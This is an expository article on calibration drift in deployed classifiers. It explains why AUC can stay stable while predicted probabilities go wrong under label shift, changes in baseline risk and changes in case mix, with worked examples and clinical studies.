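# Calibration drift with stable discrimination: why deployed classifiers keep their ranking but lose their probabilities, and how to detect it

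## What do calibration, discrimination and concept drift mean?

A probabilistic classifier uses the recorded facts about a case to estimate the probability that the case is positive, for example that a tumour is malignant or that a borrower will default. Discrimination and calibration are two separate aspects of its performance. Discrimination is how well its scores separate positive cases from negative ones, whatever the scores' absolute values. Calibration is how closely its probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 20% turn out positive.

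A classifier in daily use can keep its discrimination for years while its calibration decays. Clinicians call this decay calibration drift. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Perioperative risk scores* as a worsening over time, as populations and practices move away from those on which the model was developed. Most published measurements of it come from hospital risk models, so the terms for the problem come largely from medical statistics. The terms for its causes come from machine learning and don't correspond exactly to the medical ones.

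### Ranking and probability in ten cases

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve (also called AUROC or the c-statistic). It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell the classes apart and 1 for a model that ranks every positive case above every negative one.

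Take ten invented cases, four of them positive. The last column holds the same predictions cut in half.

| Case | Outcome | Prediction | Halved prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 90% | 45% |
| B | positive | 80% | 40% |
| C | positive | 60% | 30% |
| D | negative | 60% | 30% |
| E | negative | 40% | 20% |
| F | positive | 30% | 15% |
| G | negative | 20% | 10% |
| H | negative | 10% | 5% |
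| I | negative | 5% | 2.5% |
| J | negative | 5% | 2.5% |
| **Expected positives** | 4 observed | **4.0** | **2.0** |

Four positives and six negatives make 24 pairs. A and B each outrank all six negatives, which gives 12. C outranks five and ties with D, which counts as half, for 5.5, and F outranks four. The total is 21.5 out of 24, an AUC of 0.896.

The expected number of positives is the sum of the predictions, which is 4.0 in the original column and matches the four that occurred. Halving the predictions lowers the expected number to 2.0. The AUC stays at exactly 0.896 because it depends only on the order of the cases, which halving doesn't change. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged,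 but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

A model can also be calibrated without discriminating between cases. If it gives all ten cases a probability of 40%, its prediction exactly matches the observed frequency of four in ten, but every pair is tied, so the AUC drops to 0.5.

Real models can also have similar discrimination but different calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics*, cite a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk, so choosing by AUC alone would have favored the model with less accurate probabilities.

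### Log-odds, intercept and slope

Calibration errors are easiest to describe on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)), where log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.20, and 10% has −2.20. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so any shift in log-odds gives a valid probability. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds of 60% gives 80%, whereas doubling 60% gives an impossible 120%.

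The calibration intercept is the constant that, when added to every predicted log-odds, makes the average predicted risk match the observed event rate. Its ideal value is 0. A negative value means the model overpredicts risk, and a positive value means it underpredicts. The intercept is 0 for the original ten predictions, because the expected and observed totals already agree, and about 1.20 for the halved predictions.

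Adding 1.20 to each log-odds corrects the total but not the individual predictions. Case A ends up at 73% instead of its original 90%, and case J at 8% instead of 5%. Halving the predictions lowered their log-odds and also moved them closer together. Adding the same constant to all of them cannot restore the original spacing, because halving lowered the log-odds of a 90% prediction by 2.40 and those of a 5% prediction by only 0.72.

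The calibration slope picks up this fault of spread. To estimate it, an analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predicted log-odds:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × predicted log-odds

The coefficient b is the slope, ideally 1. If b is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. With b = 0.5 and a = 0, cases predicted at 90% turn out positive 75% of the time, cases predicted at 10% turn out positive 25% of the time, and only the predictions at 50% are right. If b is above 1, the predictions are bunched too closely around the middle. De Cock Campo explains in *Introduction to the CalibrationCurves package* that a slope below 1 is the typical sign of overfitting, in which the model has learned noise in its training data and makes overconfident predictions on new cases.

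Both faults are visible on a calibration plot, which has predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The curve lies below the diagonal if the model overpredicts throughout, and above it if the model underpredicts throughout. When predicted risk is about right on average, a slope below 1 gives a curve flatter than the diagonal, starting above it on the left and ending below it on the right. A slope above 1 gives the reverse.

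The ovarian cancer model ADNEX underestimated risk overall when Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignancies than predicted, the calibration intercept was 0.81, and the calibration curve ran above the diagonal almost everywhere. The spread of its predictions was about right, with a slope of 0.93 and a confidence interval that included 1. A coronary artery disease model tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck gave risks that were both too high overall and too extreme. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues report an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 for this model.

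Despite its name, the calibration slope measures only one part of calibration and needs to be read with the intercept. A model that overstates every log-odds by the same amount has a slope of exactly 1, but its probabilities may be badly wrong. In *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe examined 40 papers from 2016 and 2017 that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

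### Two intercepts under one name

"Calibration intercept" can mean two different numbers. Van Calster and colleagues and De Cock Campo fix the slope at 1 and estimate only the constant, which is the meaning used here. Others estimate a and b together and report a. Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, and call the fixed-slope version calibration-in-the-large.

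The intercept estimated jointly with the slope can differ greatly from the intercept estimated with the slope fixed at 1. The joint intercept, a, is the fitted log-odds of the outcome for a case predicted at 50%, where the predicted log-odds are zero. Suppose a model's predictions all cluster around 10%, about 10% of cases are positive, and the slope is 0.5. With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept is close to 0, correctly showing that predicted risk is about right on average. The joint intercept is about −1.10, which looks like severe overprediction but describes the fit at a prediction of 50%, where this model has no cases.

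This confusion appears in current work. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* estimates the two coefficients together and interprets a negative intercept as overall overprediction. This interpretation is safe when the slope is near 1 but can mislead otherwise. A reader has to check which regression produced the intercepts before comparing them across studies, or across years for one model.

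### How much agreement counts as calibration?

"Well calibrated" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues arranged them in four levels, each implying the ones before it.

Mean calibration is a weak standard because it requires only that the average prediction equal the overall event rate. Suppose a model gives a 10% risk to each of a hundred people and a 50% risk to each of another hundred, and 30 people in each group have the event. The model predicts the correct total of 60 events, but its predictions are too low for everyone in the first group and too high for everyone in the second.

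Weak calibration requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. This rules out the example just given, but two coefficients can describe only a simple curve. If a model overpredicts in one part of its range and underpredicts in another, the fitted intercept and slope can still be 0 and 1. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues warn that good values of both do not guarantee a curve close to the diagonal.

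A model is moderately calibrated if, for every probability r it predicts, the share of positives among cases given that probability is r. This is the everyday definition of calibration, and checking it requires a full calibration curve and a lot of data. The same article cites a suggested minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative cases, so a ten-case example can only illustrate the arithmetic.

Strong calibration requires the predicted probability to match the true event rate for every combination of input values. Suppose a model predicts 20% for a group with equal numbers of men, whose true rate is 30%, and women, whose true rate is 10%. The model is moderately calibrated at 20%, but it is not strongly calibrated if sex is one of its inputs. Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration unattainable in practice, so a claim that a deployed model "stayed calibrated" can refer at best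 to moderate calibration. If a study reports only an event rate or an intercept, the claim refers to mean calibration.

### Concept drift and its overlapping kinds

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines concept drift as any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, meaning how often each combination of the two occurs. The drift can be sudden, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently, or gradual, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In both cases, the relationship between sensor readings and product quality changes.

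Narrower terms name what changes and what stays put.

- Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the outcome's probability given the inputs unchanged. van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, compares a general practitioner with a specialist hospital, which sees more high-risk heart patients. If a patient of a given age and cholesterol level has the same risk in either place, only the mix of patients differs.
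- Label shift is a change in prevalence, the share of cases that are positive, that leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged. The standard example is an outbreak, which Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, use: more people have the disease, but the disease produces the same symptoms as before.
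- Real concept drift is a change in the outcome's probability given the inputs. Gama and colleagues imagine someone who reads property news while looking for a flat, buys one, and starts planning a holiday. Articles about dwellings stop being relevant and articles about holiday homes become so, though the articles themselves are the same.

According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), some authors use "concept drift" only for real concept drift and call a change in the inputs "data drift", while others use it only for continuous change and call an abrupt change "concept shift". A statement that a system showed no concept drift therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition is being used.

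The kinds of drift overlap. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) state in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that their categories are not mutually exclusive, and the outbreak shows why. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. At a prevalence of 10%, a thousand people include 80 who are ill with the symptom and 90 who are healthy with it, so someone with the symptom has a 47% chance of being ill. If the prevalence rises to 30%, 240 are ill with the symptom and 70 are healthy with it, and the chance is 77%. The symptom is still as common within each group as before, so this is label shift. But the outcome's probability given the input has risen from 47% to 77%, which meets the definition of real concept drift. The distribution of inputs has also changed, because the number of people with the symptom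 has risen from 170 in a thousand to 310.

Covariate shift and label shift usually exclude each other, though *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes degenerate cases in which both hold. If every ill person had the symptom and no healthy person did, the chance of illness given the symptom would stay at 100% even as the outbreak changed the prevalence.

The terms overlap because label shift is defined by what stays fixed, the distribution of inputs within each class, whereas real concept drift is any change in the outcome's probability given the inputs. Real concept drift therefore includes both the outbreak, in which people with the symptom are still more likely to be ill than people without it, and the case of the reader who has bought a flat, for whom the old ranking of articles is now reversed.

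## Why can the probabilities go wrong while the ranking survives?

In the outbreak example, the chance of illness given the symptom rose from 47% to 77%, but the AUC of the symptom as a test is 0.85 at both prevalences. Two separate properties of the AUC explain this. First, it stays the same when a fixed set of cases is given new scores by any strictly increasing rescaling. Second, it depends only on the distribution of scores within each class, so it does not change when the model keeps giving the same scores and only the prevalence changes.

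### Invariance to rescaling

A strictly increasing function g gives a higher output for a higher input. Applying g to every score therefore preserves the order of the scores in each pair of one positive and one negative case, and tied scores stay tied. Each pair contributes the same amount to the AUC, so the AUC does not change.

Halving the ten predictions was one such rescaling. Adding a constant to every log-odds is another, and so is multiplying every log-odds by a positive number. These rescalings can therefore give a model any calibration intercept and any positive calibration slope without changing its AUC. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the AUC describes an ideally calibrated version of a model's scores, which may be far from the scores it actually gives. Its example uses predicted hospital deaths in a public set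 of intensive care records. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the predictions were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. The sample was too small to support a general claim about the two groups.

A transformation that is increasing, but not strictly increasing, can create ties and lower the AUC. For example, doubling the predictions in the ten-case example and capping them at 100% puts cases A, B, C and D all at 100%. D, a negative, now ties with A and B, which used to outrank it, and the AUC falls from 0.896 to 0.854. Rounding probabilities or sorting them into a few risk categories can lower the AUC in the same way.

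### Invariance to prevalence

Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, writes the AUC as a formula, with S₁ for the score of a random positive case and S₀ for that of a random negative one:

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

The formula depends on the score distributions among positives and among negatives, not on how many there are of each.

If each of the six negatives in the ten-case example appears ten times, there are 4 positives and 60 negatives, and prevalence drops from 40% to about 6%. The positives now win 215 of 240 pairs instead of 21.5 of 24, so the AUC is still 0.896. But the predictions add up to 16.6 expected positives, and only 4 occur. The model has not changed, and its probabilities were right for the original population but not for this one.

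The invariance is exact here because copying leaves the distribution of scores among the negatives unchanged. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that real samples only come close to this. In an experiment in the same paper, a logistic regression was trained once and negative examples were then removed from the test set, which raised the prevalence of one label from 28% to 81%. The AUC stayed stable, but the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, is not invariant to prevalence.

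### The label shift correction

Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives the exact error in the probabilities. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) starts from a common case in which a study recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, and a model trained on them is then used in a population where the disease is much rarer.

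Let p be the prevalence in the original data and q the prevalence in the new population. Let f₁(x) be the frequency of the inputs x among positives and f₀(x) their frequency among negatives. Bayes' rule in its odds form gives, for the original population,

odds of a positive given x = p/(1−p) × f₁(x)/f₀(x)

and for the new population

odds of a positive given x = q/(1−q) × f₁(x)/f₀(x)

Label shift leaves f₁ and f₀ alone, so the ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) is the same in both lines. Dividing one line by the other removes it:

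new odds = old odds × [q/(1−q)] / [p/(1−p)]

Every case has its odds multiplied by the same number, whatever its inputs. Written with probabilities, where P is the old probability, the correction becomes

new probability = (q/p)P / [(q/p)P + ((1−q)/(1−p))(1−P)]

Multiplying the odds by a constant adds the logarithm of that constant to the log-odds. If the model was calibrated before the shift, its calibration intercept afterwards is that logarithm, and its slope is still 1.

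The derivation assumes that the within-class distributions stay fixed, which is most plausible where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. The formula also requires accurate starting probabilities, and Alexandari and colleagues warn that modern neural networks often fail to provide them. But even if the model was already miscalibrated, the observed log-odds still move by the same constant at every score, because the argument also holds with the score in place of x. If a straight line with a slope of 0.8 described the model's calibration before the shift, a parallel line describes it afterwards.

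Even the best possible classifier for one population can give unreliable probabilities when the class proportions change. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated three classes and used the optimal classifier for the original proportions. They used its output to build sets of labels meant to contain the true class at a chosen rate. After the proportions changed, the sets missed the true class too often until they corrected for the shift.

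Wrong probabilities lead to wrong decisions even when the ranking is good. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with equal numbers in two classes, then tested it on data with other class proportions. When one class made up only 10% of the test cases, the network classified 90.1% of cases correctly before correction and 94.0% after its probabilities were corrected using the true prevalence. When the test classes were equal in size, the correction made no difference. In a two-class problem, the correction never changes the order of two cases, so the whole gain comes from moving the score above which a case is classified as positive.

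### An example: prevalence falls from 10% to 5%

Suppose a model's raw scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each class, with mean 0 among negatives and mean 1.5 among positives. A random positive score minus a random negative score then has mean 1.5 and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.856, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

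At a prevalence of 10%, the model converts its scores into perfectly calibrated probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio of the positive to the negative normal curve at a score s is 1.5s − 1.125, and the log-odds of a 10% prevalence are −2.197, so the predicted log-odds are 1.5s − 3.32. For example, a score of 1.65 is 3.86 times as frequent among positives as among negatives. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.111 by 3.86 gives odds of 0.429, so the model predicts a probability of 30%.

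Now prevalence falls to 5%, and nothing else about positives or negatives changes. The prior odds drop from 0.111 to 0.0526, so the true odds of every case are 0.474 times the predicted odds. For the case predicted at 30%, the true odds are 0.203, a probability of 17%.

| Model's prediction | True probability after the fall |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 70% | 53% |
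| 90% | 81% |

The calibration intercept is log(0.474), or −0.75, and the slope is 1, so every prediction is too high by 0.75 on the log-odds scale. The size of the error varies on the probability scale. Low predictions are about twice what they should be, a prediction of 50% is 18 percentage points too high, and a prediction of 90% is only 9 points too high.

The AUC is still 0.856 because the two normal curves have not moved. The model's average prediction falls because fewer high-scoring cases now arrive, but only from 10% to 8.8%. Its predictions for 10,000 cases therefore still add up to about 880 positives, when there are 500.

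### A check on whether a shift can be label shift

Tasche proves that if two populations differ only by label shift, the AUC of the original probabilities in the original population equals the AUC of the corrected probabilities in the new one. Label shift leaves the within-class distributions unchanged, so the original probabilities have the same AUC in both populations. The correction is a strictly increasing function of the original probability, so the corrected probabilities have that AUC too.

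The proposition also implies that if the two AUCs differ by more than chance can explain, label shift alone did not cause the change. In that case, correcting for prevalence will not fully repair the probabilities.

Tasche's numerical example contains such a failure. The original population has a prevalence of 1% and an AUC of 0.802. The new one has a prevalence of 5% and a distribution of scores that no mixture of the old positives and the old negatives could produce. The label shift formula assumes such a mixture, but Tasche applied it anyway, and the corrected probabilities averaged 6% instead of the required 5%. He also computed the AUC that they imply, weighting each score by its corrected probability to get a distribution for positives and by one minus that probability to get one for negatives. The implied AUC was 0.930, although nothing in the example suggests that the model had become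 so much better at telling the classes apart.

An unchanged AUC, however, is weak evidence that prevalence has shifted, because other changes also leave AUC unchanged. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) therefore treats a shift in prevalence as one candidate explanation for miscalibration over time, to be tested against the data. A change in baseline risk is another obvious candidate.

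### When baseline risk changes

Suppose the same kinds of patients keep arriving at a hospital, but better care lowers everyone's odds of dying by the same factor. This is real concept drift. Each patient's true log-odds now equals the predicted log-odds plus a constant c, so the calibration intercept is c and the slope is 1, the same pattern that label shift produces.

The true risks are still in the same order, and the AUC stays almost constant when the outcome is rare, but the order alone does not guarantee this. Rescaling the scores leaves the AUC unchanged only if the outcomes stay the same, and here they have changed. A change in prevalence leaves it unchanged only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Here, some patients who would have died now survive, which alters the distribution in both classes.

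1. Let the predicted log-odds L follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ over all cases. If the outcome is rare, nearly everyone is negative, so the negatives have nearly the same distribution.
2. For small probabilities, the odds and the probability are nearly equal. A case's chance of being positive is therefore about e^L before the drift and e^(L+c) after it.
3. The distribution of L among positives is the overall distribution weighted by that chance. Weighting a normal curve by e^L moves its mean up by σ² and leaves its standard deviation alone. The factor e^c multiplies every weight equally, so it has no effect on the shape.
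4. The difference between a random positive and a random negative then has mean σ² and standard deviation σ√2, which gives AUC ≈ Φ(σ²/(σ√2)) = Φ(σ/√2).

The result depends only on the spread of the predicted log-odds, not on μ or c. *Variance of age-specific log incidence decomposition (VALID)* (Hopper, Dowty and colleagues, 2023) uses the same relationship for disease risk, mainly breast cancer. In its table, a spread of 0.74 corresponds to an AUC of 0.70, 1.19 to 0.80, and 1.81 to 0.90.

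The approximation becomes less accurate as the outcome becomes more common. If the predicted log-odds have a mean of −3 and a spread of 1.5, the average prediction is 9.7%. The formula gives an AUC of 0.856, while the exact value is 0.83. If every true log-odds then falls by 0.75, the event rate drops to 5.4% and the AUC rises to 0.84. With the same spread and a 50% event rate, the AUC would be 0.81. A large change in the rate of a common outcome can therefore move the AUC by a few hundredths even though the model ranks the risks as well as before.

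The average prediction stays at 9.7% after the baseline falls, because the inputs have not changed. But in the label shift example, it fell from 10% to 8.8%.

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, tested formulas of this kind in 1,600 simulated scenarios with a normally distributed predictor and five baseline risks. The formulas predicted the AUC very accurately until it reached about 0.80 to 0.90. In real data on 9,298 patients in Ontario hospitals after a heart attack, a model of death within 30 days had an AUC of 0.853, and the version of the formula that assumes equal spread in both classes gave 0.855.

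A change in measurement can have a similar effect. If a laboratory's new equipment reads higher by the same small amount for every patient, a logistic model shifts everyone's log-odds by that amount times the input's coefficient. In a simulation in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, adding a constant to one input made the model systematically overestimate risk, while the slope barely changed and the AUC did not appear to change.

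### When the slope falls

The protection ends when the relationship between score and outcome weakens. Suppose the true log-odds become a + bL, with b below 1, so that the predictions are now too extreme. In step 3 above, the weights become e^(bL), which moves the mean of the positives up by bσ² instead of σ². The rest of the argument is the same and gives

AUC ≈ Φ(bσ/√2)

With σ = 1.5, the AUC starts at 0.856 and falls to 0.83 at b = 0.9, 0.77 at b = 0.7 and 0.70 at b = 0.5. The model still ranks every case correctly by risk, but the risks are closer together, so in more pairs the negative case ranks above the positive one by chance.

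A model can have any positive slope with the same AUC, as noted earlier, because the AUC depends on the product of slope and spread. If a software update divides every predicted log-odds by 0.7, the slope falls to 0.7 but the spread rises from 1.5 to 2.14, so the product is still 1.5 and the AUC is still 0.856. If the world changes and the predictions don't, the slope may also fall to 0.7, but the spread stays at 1.5 and the product falls to 1.05, which lowers the AUC. A calibration report shows the same slope in both cases. Recalibration can restore calibrated probabilities in either case, but it cannot restore the discrimination lost in the second.

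A real weakening of the relationship can go unnoticed if the cases also become more varied, because the two effects on the AUC can cancel out. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) simulates this. Between the original and the new population, the standard deviation of the predictor rose from 1 to 1.5, and its true coefficient fell from 3 to 2. The product of the two is 3 in both populations, and the median AUC was 0.92 in both. With the original coefficient, the wider spread would have raised the AUC to 0.96. A permutation test based on the change in AUC rejected the hypothesis that the two populations were alike in only 1% to 3% of the simulated samples.

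The same thing appears in Nieboer and colleagues' data on head injuries. Their model of death within six months had an AUC of 0.71 in the trial on which they developed it and 0.72 in a dataset called HIT I. With correct coefficients, it should have reached 0.77 in HIT I, because the predicted log-odds were 1.4 times as spread out there.

The AUC can hold steady even though the relationship has weakened, and it can also fall while the model's probabilities are still correct, just because the patients are more alike. In another of their simulations, the coefficient stayed correct and only the spread shrank, from 1 to 0.75, yet the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88.

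In practice, baseline, slope and spread often change together. In *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) fitted a model of death after head injury to 1,716 patients in European hospitals and applied it to 3,135 patients elsewhere. Given the spread of predicted risks in the new hospitals, a valid model would have had an AUC of 0.83. The jointly estimated slope and intercept there were 0.90 and 1.44, and accounting for both reduced the expected AUC to 0.78. By the rare-outcome formula, the slope alone would lower it to about 0.80. Death after a serious head injury is not rare, so the much higher baseline risk probably explains part of the remaining drop.

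### Changes that damage the ranking

A change in prevalence can also break the invariance if the new positives differ from the old ones. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, defend using the AUC under changing prevalence but concede this case. In their example of mobile phone fraud, fraudsters and legitimate customers each come in several kinds with different calling behavior. If fraud rises because one kind of fraudster becomes more active, the distribution of inputs among the positives changes along with their number.

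The overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each kind of positive, weighted by their shares. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.95 for crude fraud and 0.65 for subtle fraud. With equal amounts of each, its overall AUC is 0.80. If subtle fraud grows to 80% of all fraud, the overall AUC drops to 0.71, even though the AUC for each kind hasn't changed.

Unlike a constant error, which shifts all cases together, random error in the inputs shifts cases by different amounts and can change their ranking. In the measurement-error simulations in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, predictive performance deteriorated when an input's recorded value became more weakly related to its true value.

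The order of the true risks can also change, but this does not always lower the AUC. Suppose a new risk factor appears that is not among the model's inputs and is unrelated to its score. When outcomes are rare, the new factor raises the event rate by about the same factor at every score, so the model's AUC hardly changes, although a model that included the new factor could rank cases better.

The AUC has to fall when the risks are reordered so that they no longer rise with the score. For example, a model might give three groups of 1,000 cases each probabilities of 5%, 15% and 40%, all of them correct. There are 600 positives and the AUC is 0.74. If the 15% group then turns out positive 40% of the time and the 40% group 15% of the time, the AUC drops to 0.57. No strictly increasing function of the score can repair this, because it would leave the cases in the same wrong order. The calibration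 slope falls from 1 to about 0.2. But there are still 600 positives, as many as the model predicts, so the calibration intercept remains 0, and a monitor that compared only the predicted and observed totals would miss the change.

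## Which changes in the world break calibration, and which break discrimination?

When the mix of patients changes, a model may lose either its calibration or its discrimination, and van Amsterdam argues that which one it loses depends on whether it predicts from cause to effect or from effect to cause. A diagnostic model usually predicts a cause from its effects, such as a heart attack from the chest pain and abnormal electrocardiogram it produces. A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes. For example, it may use age and cholesterol level to predict a heart attack in the next ten years.

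### Predicting from effects and predicting from causes

In this framework, a shift in case mix is a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same. In a diagnostic model, the outcome causes the inputs, so a case-mix shift is label shift. In a prognostic model, the inputs cause the outcome, so it is covariate shift.

As the outbreak example showed, label shift leaves the AUC unchanged but makes the probabilities wrong. Covariate shift usually does the reverse. If the model predicts the outcome's true probability for every combination of inputs, the probabilities stay correct on average however the mix of patients changes, as long as the new patients' inputs fall within the range of the old ones. The AUC usually changes because it depends on how widely the patients' risks vary.

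Sometimes a third factor causes both the input and the outcome. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so yellow fingers can help predict lung cancer without causing it or resulting from it. If the number of smokers changes, the framework guarantees neither calibration nor discrimination.

In a simulation in the same paper, the prevalence of illness is 20% in screening, 33% in general practice and 50% in the hospital. The diagnostic model has one input, which is normally distributed with mean 0 in healthy people, mean 1 in ill people and standard deviation 1 in both. The AUC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76 in all three settings, but a model calibrated for screening understates the odds of illness in the hospital by a factor of four, so a hospital patient whose predicted risk is 20% has an actual risk of 50%.

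For the prognostic model, the simulation draws each patient's true risk from a distribution that differs between settings, and the model's input is the log-odds of that risk. The average risk is 9% in screening and 33% in both general practice and the hospital, but risk varies less among hospital patients. A model calibrated in one setting stays calibrated in the others, but its AUC changes. The simulation's parameters imply an AUC of about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in the hospital.

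Finding that a model's calibration and AUC both stay the same in a new hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust. Van Amsterdam reasons that the two hospitals' patients probably did not differ in any way that matters. A change in only one of the two measures is better evidence of robustness.

### How well the theory has been tested

van Amsterdam tested the theory on a public registry of cardiovascular prediction models, which had the necessary data for 1,170 validations of 342 models. The change in AUC from the original study to the validation varied less for diagnostic models, as the theory predicts. Its variance was about 0.12 times that for prognostic models. Put the other way round, the prognostic variance was 8.2 times the diagnostic one, with an interval from 3.41 to 15.10.

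Only 16 of those validations tested diagnostic models, and they covered 11 models. The interval matches what a standard F-test gives if every validation is independent, but many of them tested the same model, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The registry also had no quantitative data on calibration, so the test could not show whether prognostic models stay calibrated.

*Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* (2023) provides some supporting evidence on calibration from simulated populations that differed in age, a genetic risk factor and levels of the protein tau. Models stayed calibrated when they used only direct causes of impairment as predictors, but not when they used its consequences. The pattern appeared with logistic regression, lasso regression, random forests and gradient boosting, but according to the paper it holds only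 for models that start out very well calibrated.

The assumption of pure label shift often fails for real diagnostic models, because their inputs include causes of the disease, such as age, as well as symptoms. The disease can also look different from one clinic to the next. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centers. At oncology centers, 26% of patients had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% elsewhere. Label shift alone would not have changed the AUCs, but they ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at oncology centers and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

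### Why do prognostic models show the opposite pattern?

If case mix alone changed, a prognostic model's AUC would move and its calibration would hold. Published studies mostly report the reverse. Van Calster and colleagues write that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination to differences in place and time, and they cite prognostic models for heart surgery and kidney injury that increasingly overpredicted risk while their AUCs stayed roughly steady.

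These findings are consistent with the theory, but they mean that something other than a pure case-mix shift happened, or that the models were not fully calibrated to begin with.

The most direct explanation for calibration drift is that the outcome's probability given the inputs changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,344 intensive care admissions in southern Poland from 2010 to 2020. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of death in the last fifth of admissions were 0.82 times those in the first fifth. A model fitted to the earlier admissions overpredicted the risk of death in the last fifth, with a calibration intercept of −0.20, but its AUC held steady and its calibration slope stayed near 1.

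Liberski and colleagues call this level drift, and contrast it with structural drift, in which the weights of the inputs no longer apply. Some weights did change, since 15 of 37 characteristics in the adjusted model had significantly different associations with death in different periods, but the changes partly canceled out. The registry had no severity score that covered the whole decade, so the later patients may have been less ill in ways that nobody recorded.

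Another possibility is that the model was never right for every combination of inputs. The theory's guarantee requires strong calibration, and real models reach moderate calibration at best. The model in the earlier example predicts 20% for a group made up equally of men, whose true rate is 30%, and women, whose true rate is 10%. If men become 80% of the group, 26% of cases will be positive. If sex is one of the inputs, the model was misspecified from the start, and its errors for men and women no longer cancel out. If sex is not an input, the probability of the outcome given the inputs has risen from 20% to 26%, even though no man's or woman's risk has changed.

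A model can also be out of date when it is first deployed. If an outcome becomes steadily more common during five years of data collection, the resulting model is calibrated to the middle of that period, as Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*.

The AUC stays stable partly because a change in baseline risk barely affects it. The spread of risks also affects the AUC, but it probably varies less within one hospital or registry over a few years than between a general practice and a specialist clinic. In some cases, a wider spread may offset the effect of a weaker relationship between predictors and outcome, as in the head injury data described earlier.

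### The same model after nine changes

The model from the earlier example assigns probabilities of 5%, 15% and 40% to three groups of 1,000 cases each. All three probabilities are correct, and the AUC is 0.74. The table shows the result of nine invented changes, each applied separately.

| Change | Intercept | Slope | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Label shift: prevalence falls from 20% to 10% | −0.81 | 1 | 0.74 |
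| A treatment halves everyone's odds | −0.69 | 1 | 0.74 |
| A treatment halves the risk of the 40% group only | −0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Coders miss 30% of positives at random | −0.49 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Coders record 5% of negatives as positive | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| New equipment adds 0.5 to every predicted log-odds | −0.50 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Inputs are missing for a random 30% of cases, and the model gives them all 5% | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
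| Case mix narrows: the groups now have 500, 2,000 and 500 cases | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
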